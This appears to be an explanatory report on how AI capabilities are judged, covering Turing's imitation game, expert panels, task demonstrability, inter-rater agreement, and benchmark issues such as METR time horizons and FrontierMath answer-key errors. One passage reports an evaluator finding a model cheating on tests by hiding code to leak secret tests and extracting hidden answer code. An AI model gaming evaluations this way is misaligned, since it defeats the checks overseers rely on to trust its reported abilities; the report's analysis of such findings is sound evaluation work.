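# How to Tell Whether an AI Can Do a Task: Objective Scores and Human Panels

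## What it means to say that an AI can do a task

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a *capability* if it can carry out a type of task under stated conditions, and can do so again when the details change. A *task* is a piece of work with a given starting point and a required output, such as choosing a move from a chess position, translating a German letter into English, or turning a brief for a pop song into a finished recording. One good output does not establish a capability, since the system may have seen the same item in training or succeeded by chance. Anyone who claims that an AI can do something therefore needs a test, and the tests in use take two broad forms.

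One way to grade an AI's work is *objective scoring*, in which a fixed rule gives the same score whoever applies it. The rule may be an answer key, a set of automatic checks that a computer program has to pass, or the result of a game. Researchers often gather tasks into a *benchmark*, a standard set with a method of grading, to compare one system with another, or this year's systems with last year's.

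In the other form, a *panel* of laypeople or specialists reads, watches or listens to the output and gives a verdict. In a *blind test*, the organisers do not tell the panel which items came from a machine and which from a human. The human work in such a test is the *comparator*. The choice of comparator matters because passing for a hit record is much harder than passing for an amateur's demo tape. A common measure is the *detection rate*, the share of judgments that correctly identify the machine's work. If the judge must choose between two items, guessing gives a detection rate of 50% on average.

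### The task list of 2016

Forecasters especially need to specify in advance what counts as success, because a prediction about AI is of little use if nobody can agree later whether it came true. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. The respondents estimated when 32 *milestones*, or described achievements, would become feasible, with each milestone going to a random subset of at least 24 people. The full wording is in *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The page describes the tasks as "relatively well specified". That description is fair, but the qualifier is needed because the entries differ a good deal in what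 would count as success.

Some entries name a result. The one on the board game Go requires a system to defeat the best players, which needs no judging because the rules of Go determine who has won. But the entry also requires "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". AI Impacts added that AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the professional Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. On those estimates, AlphaGo had played two thousand times as many games as Lee, so a program trained the same way could beat every living player and still miss the milestone. The wording also leaves open which players are "the best", how many games they would have to lose, and how to count old games that a professional has studied but not played. Limits on training may greatly affect a forecast. The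 pooled estimates reached even odds for the Go entry after 17.6 years, compared with 6 years for beating the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2 at least half the time, an entry with no limit on training.

Other entries compare the machine with a person. For translation, it has to be about as good as someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", and this has to hold "for most types of text, and for most popular languages". The comparison is explicit and the bar is modest, but "about as good" still needs a measure and somebody to apply it. A reader who cares about fluent prose and a reader who checks for omissions may disagree about which of two translations is better. "Most types of text" is also ambiguous, since it could mean most genres or most of the text that people actually want translated.

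People also tend to drop the comparator when they shorten a claim. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues listed translation, by 2024, among the activities in which researchers predicted that AI would "outperform humans", and their chart's caption described the milestones as matching or surpassing expert or professional performance. But for translation, the respondents had considered rough equality with someone unskilled at translating. Someone who read only the abstract would think the prediction was much stronger than the one on the questionnaire.

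Another condition is that listeners can't tell the AI's output from a human's. One entry requires a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift", with Swift only an example of "a particular artist". The comparison is again fairly clear, and the word "new" helps, because listeners could recognise an existing song from memory. But the entry leaves almost everything about the panel open. "Experienced" could mean that the listeners hear a lot of pop music, know Swift's albums by heart, or produce records for a living. The entry doesn't specify the number of listeners or songs, the length of the extract, or whether the developers may generate a thousand songs and submit the best. It is also unclear whether "can't distinguish" applies to the average listener or to every listener. A neighbouring entry, on reading text aloud, requires a recording that "can't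 be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener", which sets a higher standard for the judge and, read literally, reduces the panel to one person.

Some entries fit none of these types. A history essay succeeds if it "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors", so a teacher and a piece of software decide, and the definition mentions no human essay. A pop song succeeds if it is "good enough to reach the US Top 40". Chart places depend on promotion and fame as well as on the song, and "good enough" could cover a song that never charted because nobody released it. Whoever later judges the forecasts has to interpret such wording, and may interpret it differently from the forecasters.

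### Turing's game and his jury

The idea of letting human judges decide what a machine can do goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. He first tried it with chess in 1948, according to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026). Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed the version that became famous, a game to replace the question "Can machines think?"

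Three people play Turing's imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both and must decide which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Their answers are typed so that their voices give nothing away. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The machine therefore has to fool the interrogator only as often as a man attempting a similar deception would. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes this as a case-control design on two levels. The hidden human is the control within each round, and the game between a man and a woman is the control for the game with the machine.

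Turing's own sample dialogue shows how much such a test can differ from objective scoring. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the player answers 105,621 after about thirty seconds. The correct sum is 105,721, so an answer key would mark the reply wrong. In the game, though, the error and the pause both help the player seem human, because people are slow at sums and make mistakes. Turing also conceded that a capable machine might fail the test. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by his arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way very unlike a human's. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well regardless. That is a reasonable defense of what a pass means, but it doesn't address the case of a capable machine that fails.

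Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes for questions, would identify the players correctly at most 70% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so a machine that only just met this mark would still lose more often than not. Turing mentioned that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics, but he did not say how many. Gonçalves counts four different pairings of players in the paper and concludes that Turing was offering a thought experiment, not a laboratory protocol. The changing conditions support this reading. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his prediction would come from waiting and then "doing the experiment described", and later researchers have run versions of it.

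A jury replaced the test's single interrogator in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In the version in Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), the jury asks the questions and judges "quite a number of times", and sometimes it really is dealing with a man. The machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of the jury is "taken in by the pretence". *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes the jury as exchanging text with only one contestant at a time, either a computer or a human, so the jurors can no longer compare the two side by side.

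Turing wanted jurors who "should not be expert about machines". *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces this choice to Turing's quarrel with critics who took human superiority for granted. If an ordinary person could not identify the machine in a blind test, the critics' confidence would look misplaced. The restriction is also practical, since an engineer might spot the machine by a known fault that has nothing to do with the quality of its conversation. It applies only to knowledge of machines, so a poet who had never touched a computer could sit on Turing's jury and question the contestant about sonnets. Later users of the panel idea have often misread it as excluding experts in any subject.

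In the same broadcast, Turing let the jury ask anything and the machine use "all sorts of tricks", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He said that with no questions barred, a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand a chance. His 1950 forecast of about fifty years was for a five-minute conversation and a 70% mark, so the two forecasts need not contradict each other.

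Researchers have since run both forms of the game, and the results show why a panel needs a comparator. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used the form with one contestant. After five minutes, participants judged GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to be human in 54% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without comparisons. Participants judged ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, to be human in 22% of cases and real humans to be human in only 67%, so the real humans would also have failed a test with a pass mark of 90%.

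A year later the same researchers had each participant talk to a human and a machine at once. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that participants took the newer model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. This is a pass in the ordinary sense, but strict indistinguishability would put the detection rate close to 50%, and here it was 27%. The participants could tell the two apart rather well, but they attached the labels the wrong way round. With the same instructions, LLaMa-3.1 was taken for the human 56% of the time, which is much nearer to an even split, though failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

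A panel's verdict also depends on who is on it. Turing wrote in 1948, in a passage that Gonçalves quotes, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If so, judges with different training may reach different verdicts on the same output, so the choice of judges is part of the test.

### Feigenbaum's expert judges

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum drew that conclusion half a century later. He had spent his career on expert systems, programs that match specialists in a narrow field, and none of them could have passed Turing's test. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) objected that Turing's judge has to combine many different abilities into a single opinion about how human the behaviour seems. A machine as good as Einstein at physical theory but poor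 at everyday language would fail. He proposed testing only the quality of reasoning.

In Feigenbaum's version, the organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the judge and the hidden human are both members of the US National Academy. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague. The organisers may restrict the exchange to the jargon of the field so that small talk does not decide the result. The judge then tries to pick out the fellow member "at better than chance level". Feigenbaum suggested several rounds with different pairs of members, and considered the challenge met if one of the three judges could not choose reliably. He did not say how many rounds are needed or what error rate counts as unreliable.

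The proposal makes the judge an expert in the subject and compares the machine with an elite scientist instead of an ordinary person. Passing would be much harder than passing Turing's test, but the result alone would not show how much of the added difficulty came from the judge and how much from the scientist. The test also keeps a weakness of Turing's game, in which a machine can lose by outperforming people, for example by adding too quickly and accurately. Feigenbaum pointed out that a machine far beyond human ability would be easy to identify because it would offer theories that no human had yet reached.

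A report that an AI can now write songs, translate novels or repair software leaves three questions open. The first is whether the test measures the work's correctness, its quality, or its resemblance to what people make. The second is who should judge the work, since a fan, a professional and a programmer look for different things. The third is when the capability counts as reached, if its description allows more than one answer.

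## Tasks with a right answer and tasks of judgment

A test can measure whether work is correct only if the task has a correct result. The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who studied how groups solve problems, sorted tasks on this basis in 1980. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, call his scheme the most influential classification of mental tasks for groups. Laughlin called a task *intellective* if it has a demonstrably correct answer and the group succeeds by finding it. Algebra problems are the usual example. He called a task *judgmental* if it has no such answer and the group succeeds by reaching a collective decision, as a jury does.

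The two labels mark the ends of a continuum. Levine and Smith place algebra near the intellective end, along with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Near the judgmental end they place mock jury verdicts, questions of attitude, and "choice dilemmas", in which a group advises an imaginary person on whether to take a risk. They find brainstorming hard to place, because anyone can count the ideas a group produces, but deciding which ones are good takes judgment.

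Laughlin classified work that people do together. In a test of an AI, one party produces the work and another grades it, so this report adapts Laughlin's definitions. A *determinate task* is one whose result can be shown to be right or wrong by a standard that competent people share. A *judgmental task* has no demonstrably correct result, so success depends on an evaluative or aesthetic judgment.

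### The four conditions for a demonstrable answer

Laughlin and his co-author Ellis explained in 1986 what "demonstrable" requires. They gave four conditions, which are necessary and together sufficient:

1. The group agrees on a conceptual system, verbal or mathematical, for solving the problem.
2. The group has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. Members who have the wrong answer are able to recognise the right one when someone proposes it.
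4. Members who have the right answer have the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others.

Suppose a group has to find *x* when 3*x* + 4 = 19. Everyone accepts the rules of algebra, and the equation contains all the information they need. A member who thinks the answer is 6 can substitute it, get 22, and see the mistake, and a member who has found 5 can show in a few seconds that it works. If the equation were 3*x* + *y* = 19, the group would still agree about algebra but would not have enough information, since *x* could be 5 with *y* equal to 4, or 6 with *y* equal to 1. The group could not show by discussion that either answer was the right one.

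People's beliefs about whether they have enough information may also affect how they work. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested whether groups overlook fewer of the facts known to only some of their members when they think a right answer exists. University students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, and others believed they did not. But a group can believe it has enough evidence to determine the answer when it doesn't.

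Two of the conditions depend on the people as much as the problem. A proof in number theory may meet all four conditions among number theorists but not among passers-by, who could not recognise a correct proof. The definition of a determinate task therefore refers to competent people. Even competent people may lack motivation. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the business scholar Nate Meikle points out that someone may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer. He concludes that groups make better decisions the more their members can show that their own proposals are correct and recognise when other people's are.

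An answer key removes most of these difficulties in testing an AI. The test writer has already worked out the answer and satisfied other experts that it is right, so the grader needs neither the skill nor the patience to follow a demonstration. The shared standard need not be mathematical. A discussion of team performance from the US National Academies distinguishes answers that are correct by axiom, such as a sum, from results that prove correct or workable in practice, such as a jigsaw piece that fits or a car that runs.

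### McGrath's classification of group tasks

The psychologist Joseph McGrath built Laughlin's distinction into a larger scheme in 1984. He arranged group tasks in a circle with four quarters, one for each goal a group might have, and divided each quarter in two. According to AcaWiki's *Typology of tasks*, one axis runs from cooperation to conflict and the other from conceptual to behavioural outcomes. The examples below show where some tasks for an AI might fit in the scheme.

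| Goal | Type of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Planning | Draw up a schedule for moving an office |
| Generate | Creativity | Compose a pop song |
| Choose | Intellective | Solve an equation |
| Choose | Decision-making | Pick which of two songs to release |
| Negotiate | Cognitive conflict | Settle a disagreement about how to read a contract |
| Negotiate | Mixed-motive conflict | Agree on a price with a seller |
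| Execute | Contest | Win a game of Go |
| Execute | Performance | Run five kilometres as fast as possible |

Laughlin's two kinds of task, intellective and judgmental, fill only the "choose" quarter of McGrath's circle. Much of the work people want from an AI belongs in the other quarters, such as composing a song, which means generating something. But we can still ask of any task in the circle whether a result is demonstrably right. A game of Go and a timed race both count as determinate tasks, even though McGrath would not have called them intellective. Composing a song is a judgmental task, although no group has to reach a decision about it.

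The University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving* divides intellective tasks into those with objectively correct answers and those with answers defined by experts. In a training exercise, for instance, a group might rank pieces of survival equipment and be scored against a ranking by specialists. The scoring is objective, but the answer key records what the specialists thought, and a participant who disagreed with it might have good reasons. A benchmark with an answer key can therefore include a good deal of human judgment from before the test began.

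### Difficulty, cost of checking and number of answers

Having a right answer doesn't make a task easy, though people often confuse the two. Choosing the nicer of two holiday photographs is an easy task of judgment. Factoring is the standard example of an extremely hard task with a right answer. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but anyone who has them can prove it in a split second by multiplying them.

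Cook's example also shows that checking a result can take far less effort than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap "asymmetry of verification" and notes that its size and direction vary. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking is harder. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

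Whether a task has a right answer is separate from how much work it takes to check one. Once researchers have agreed on a measure, such as deaths from heart disease over ten years, a diet either improves it or doesn't, however long the study takes. A listener can decide in two seconds whether a joke is funny, but no one can prove to someone who didn't laugh that it was. Preparation can make checking easier without changing the kind of task, because the problem already had a right answer. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check and that good test cases do much the same for some programming problems.

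As an example, Wei writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can see whether a photograph uploads, but would probably not notice a security hole or a design that will fail when a million people log in at once. The check is quick partly because it covers only some of what "working properly" means.

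Wei uses the distinction to argue that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what good solutions are (which he calls "objective truth"), checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Most of these properties describe the feedback available to a developer, and a task of judgment may have several of them. For example, millions of users clicking on the songs they like would give fast, plentiful feedback about a matter of taste. Verifier's law is therefore compatible with rapid progress on some tasks of judgment, provided that people's verdicts are consistent enough to learn from.

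A determinate task may also have many acceptable results. Wei's example is naming a Dutch soccer player, which has thousands of correct answers and no best one. Similarly, a theorem may have several valid proofs, and a programmer can write a sorting routine in many ways. A task of judgment may have few possible results, as when a criminal jury chooses between two verdicts. The number of acceptable results mainly affects how a task is graded. A grader can compare the AI's answer with a key if only one answer is correct, but needs a rule for recognising any correct answer if there are many.

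### "Crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, draw a similar distinction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. For fuzzy tasks, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. One of the paper's examples is deciding what a piece of research implies.

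Another of their examples, identifying objects in images, shows that a task can be fuzzy without being judgmental. Most people can see at once whether a photograph contains a bus, but would struggle to write a rule that tells buses from vans in every photograph. The criterion is fuzzy because nobody can state it fully. But a photograph either contains a bus or doesn't, and the photographer could usually settle a disagreement by going back to the street to check, so the task is close to determinate by Laughlin's standard.

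Other writers use "fuzzy" in still other ways. The French AI safety centre CeSIA's textbook describes fuzzy tasks as lacking clear, objective criteria for success, which is close to "judgmental". In *benchmarking real work*, the word simply means hard to evaluate. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because there is no safe way to get feedback on it. For example, whether a powerful AI would cause serious harm once released has a true answer, but releasing it to find out could cause the harm. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so they too assume that judgments on these tasks can be correct or incorrect. A reader therefore has to work out whether a "fuzzy" task has no correct result, or has one that nobody can define precisely or establish without unacceptable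 effort or harm.

*benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a collection of software tasks, contain too few fuzzy tasks and so might overestimate what AI can do on long projects. The argument is plausible whichever meaning of "fuzzy" is used, because benchmark authors have good reason to leave out work that they can't grade cheaply and reliably. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing benchmark tasks, requires a program that can check each solution and tells authors to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun".

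### Four mixed cases

Real tasks often combine determinate and judgmental parts. Four entries from the 2016 list by AI Impacts show how to separate them.

**A publishable theorem.** The system must "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and must also come up with the theorems. Whether a proof is valid has a definite answer. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims. Referees sometimes miss errors in ordinary written proofs, but whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on their opinion.

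To be "publishable in top mathematics journals", a theorem must be interesting and important in the judgment of editors and referees, as well as new and provable. The sum of two 900-digit numbers that nobody has added before is new and provable, but no journal would print it. This judgment matters more because the system has to generate the theorems itself. If it proved a famous conjecture instead, mathematicians' earlier attempts would already have established that the result was important. The same list includes the Putnam competition, a student contest that involves almost no mathematical taste because the organisers choose the questions and already have solutions.

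In the quicksort task, the system has to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". Quicksort puts a list in order by picking one item, moving smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeating the process on each side. Automatic tests of the output can show that the list is in order, but not that the program uses quicksort, because a single line that calls Python's built-in sorting function would produce the same list. Someone has to inspect the code to check that, but any competent programmer would reach the same answer.

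Efficiency can be measured once someone specifies what to measure. On 1,000 different numbers in random order, a simple quicksort makes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If it always picks the first item as its pivot and the list is already in order, it makes 499,500. Whether that program counts as efficient depends on the lists it will be used to sort. Conciseness can also be measured, in lines or characters, but the shortest possible program is often very hard to read. Programmers still have to judge how readable the code is and how much extra length that readability justifies. A maintainer reviewing the code for a real project would make this judgment among others.

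One sample history essay question is how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. A grader can check dates, quotations and claims about the use of whale oil, though Wei says that checking an essay might take longer than writing it. A plagiarism detector gives an objective score, but a high score doesn't prove that the writer copied. The quality of the argument is a matter of judgment. A mark scheme can narrow the teacher's discretion, for example by awarding a point for mentioning lubricants, but deciding what earns a point also takes judgment.

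The phrase "would receive high grades" turns a question about quality into a prediction about what teachers will do, which an experiment can settle. If the organisers hand the essay to a teacher, the grade it receives is a plain fact. The same is true of "publishable". But the grade is also a judgment, and another teacher might have given a different one.

**A factual question with no definite answer.** The system must give "good answers" to questions such as "What causes the demographic transition?", "Is the thylacine extinct?" and "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" These questions are indefinite for different reasons, and Laughlin and Ellis's conditions help explain why. The demographic transition is the fall in death rates and then birth rates that countries tend to go through as they develop. Scholars have plenty of data on it but don't fully agree on how much each cause contributes,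 so they lack a shared system for reaching one answer.

The last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, died in a Tasmanian zoo in 1936. Everyone agrees on what extinction means, but nobody has complete information. Finding one live animal would settle the question, while no search can cover every place one might be. The chiropractor question involves both measurement and values. Researchers can estimate how often patients are injured, but someone has to decide what rate counts as "safe" and which other treatment to compare it with. In all three cases, a grader can check the facts an answer cites but must use judgment to decide whether the answer gives them sensible weight and expresses the right amount of doubt.

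### What agreement between judges can show

When it isn't obvious where a task lies on the continuum, one practical approach is to give the same outputs to several competent judges, have them work separately, and see how often they agree. If the judges share a standard and can apply it, their verdicts should nearly always match. Raw agreement is misleading, however, because two judges who toss coins will agree about half the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as *Cohen's kappa* and written κ:

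κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of items on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall mix of verdicts but assigned them to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose that two teachers each read 100 history essays and mark every one "high" or "not high", with these invented results:

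| | Teacher B: high | Teacher B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A: high | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Teacher A: not high | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The teachers agree on 40 + 30 = 70 essays, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. Teacher A calls 60% of the essays high and Teacher B calls 50% high, so by chance they would both say "high" for 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the essays and both say "not high" for 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The sum, *p*ₑ, is 0.50, so κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This means the teachers achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

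Now suppose that two programmers check whether 100 sorting programs work. Each passes 60, and they disagree about only four. Then *p*ₒ is 0.96, *p*ₑ is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52, and κ is about 0.92. The contrast suggests that "puts the list in order" is much nearer the determinate end than "deserves a high grade". For a mixed task such as quicksort, it makes sense to calculate kappa separately for correctness and readability, since a single figure wouldn't show how closely the raters agreed on each.

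No value of kappa separates the two kinds of task, and a low value can have other causes. The judges may be tired or have vague instructions. They may also lack expertise: two laypeople guessing at the validity of proofs would get a kappa near 0, even though each proof is either valid or not. Kappa can also be low because nearly all the items are of one kind. If two judges each pass 95 of 100 programs but fail different ones, they agree on 90% of the programs, but kappa is about −0.05. With so few failures, chance alone would produce about 90% agreement, so we can learn little about the task from this kappa.

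High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, either. *Good Benchmarks* suggests a rough check on whether a task is well specified. If two experts each wrote a program to verify solutions, any solution that passed one program should pass the other. This is a sensible way to test whether the experts understand the task in the same way. But if both forget to try an empty list, both programs will approve code that crashes when given one. Whole professions can share a mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. Two physicists of the time, answering separately, would probably have agreed that it existed. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

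Judges can also agree when there is no right answer, as when nearly everyone prefers a singer who is in tune. A more direct test of whether a task has a demonstrably right answer is to have the judges give separate verdicts and then argue. A programmer who passed a faulty sorting routine will change the verdict on seeing it put a list in the wrong order, even if everyone else on the panel passed it too. A teacher who gave an essay a high mark can understand all of a colleague's objections and reasonably leave the mark as it is.

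## What an objective score establishes

If an AI writes 100 sorting routines and 92 of them pass a set of automatic checks, its score is 92%. That figure is a fact about those routines and those checks. Five more general steps lie behind the claim that the AI can write sorting routines, and someone has to make a choice at each:

1. Choose the items that will stand for the task, such as 100 requests for a sorting routine.
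2. Fix the grading rule, here the checks that each routine has to pass.
3. Set a pass mark, such as 90%.
4. Run the system under stated conditions, including the tools it may use and the time it gets.
5. Generalize from the items to the task, by concluding that the AI would do about as well on requests outside the set.

If one of these steps goes wrong, the score can be arithmetically correct and the claim still false.

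### Choosing the items

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports many of its results as a *time horizon*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AIs usually finish much faster than people.

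Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set. In March, METR (2026) recalculated this as 7 hours 11 minutes using only its private tasks. Excluding the public tasks is a reasonable precaution, because a developer could have trained a model on them. But the public tasks make up only about 15% of the set, and nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On the four that Anthropic's previous model had not already mastered, the average success rate rose from 25% to over 96%.

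Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. About 230 tasks have to cover the whole range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its horizons, and its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction.

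### Fixing the grading rule

An answer key can be wrong. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, and a typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page gives the share of problems with errors as 42%. According to a breakdown by systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

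A wrong answer key can mark a correct solution wrong or reward a system that repeats the author's mistake. If the problem itself is badly stated, it may have no right answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a digital agency, reports that all the models' scores rose after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The old scores therefore probably understated what the models could do, although dropping 12 bad problems would also tend to raise the percentages. Claims that one model was better than another held up well. A forecast of when a model would first reach 80% would have been harder to judge, because the answer could depend on which version of the key the judges used. Other benchmarks have such faults too. For example, OpenAI found flawed tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

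Even a correct answer key doesn't settle what counts as solving a problem. METR (2026) reported more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than it had detected in any public model tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

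Output of this kind can satisfy an automatic grader, so METR had to decide how to treat it. The decision made an enormous difference to Sol's 50% time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

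All three results come from the same set of attempts. Discarding the suspect attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a leaked answer as the skill the task was meant to test. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared.

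### Setting the pass mark

Someone who hears that a model has a 12-hour horizon might expect to be able to leave it with a day's work. But at 12 hours the model has only an even chance. To find that point, METR fits a curve to each model's record of passes and failures:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. To find the horizon for a different pass mark *p*, we solve for *t*:

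*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For a pass mark of 80%, the expression in the first bracket is 1/4. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. According to the curve, Opus 4.6 has about a two in three chance of completing a software task that takes a person four hours, so it can do such tasks if the pass mark is 50% but not if it is 80%.

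A stricter pass mark lowers the figure much further. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, though nobody should take this extrapolation literally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page explains that METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

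The shape of the fitted curve also affects the time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy, which made the curve shallow. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

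Changing the pass mark can change which model is ahead. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, collects METR's figures for several models. At a 50% pass mark, xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 shared the previous record of 20 minutes with Claude 4 Opus, so Grok 4's horizon must have been shorter.

The right pass mark depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it. A programmer who can test the result in a minute may be happy with a 50% success rate, but a hospital that lets an AI alter patient records without review would need a much higher one. Trying again doesn't always help. GPT-5 had a success rate near 50% on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, but METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third.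 The outcome varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

### Running the system under stated conditions

A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software that presents each item, carries out the model's actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. It consists of simple turn-based games whose rules and aim the player has to work out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the AI needs with the number that people needed.

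In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the new model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The higher came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

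The headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at the same level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
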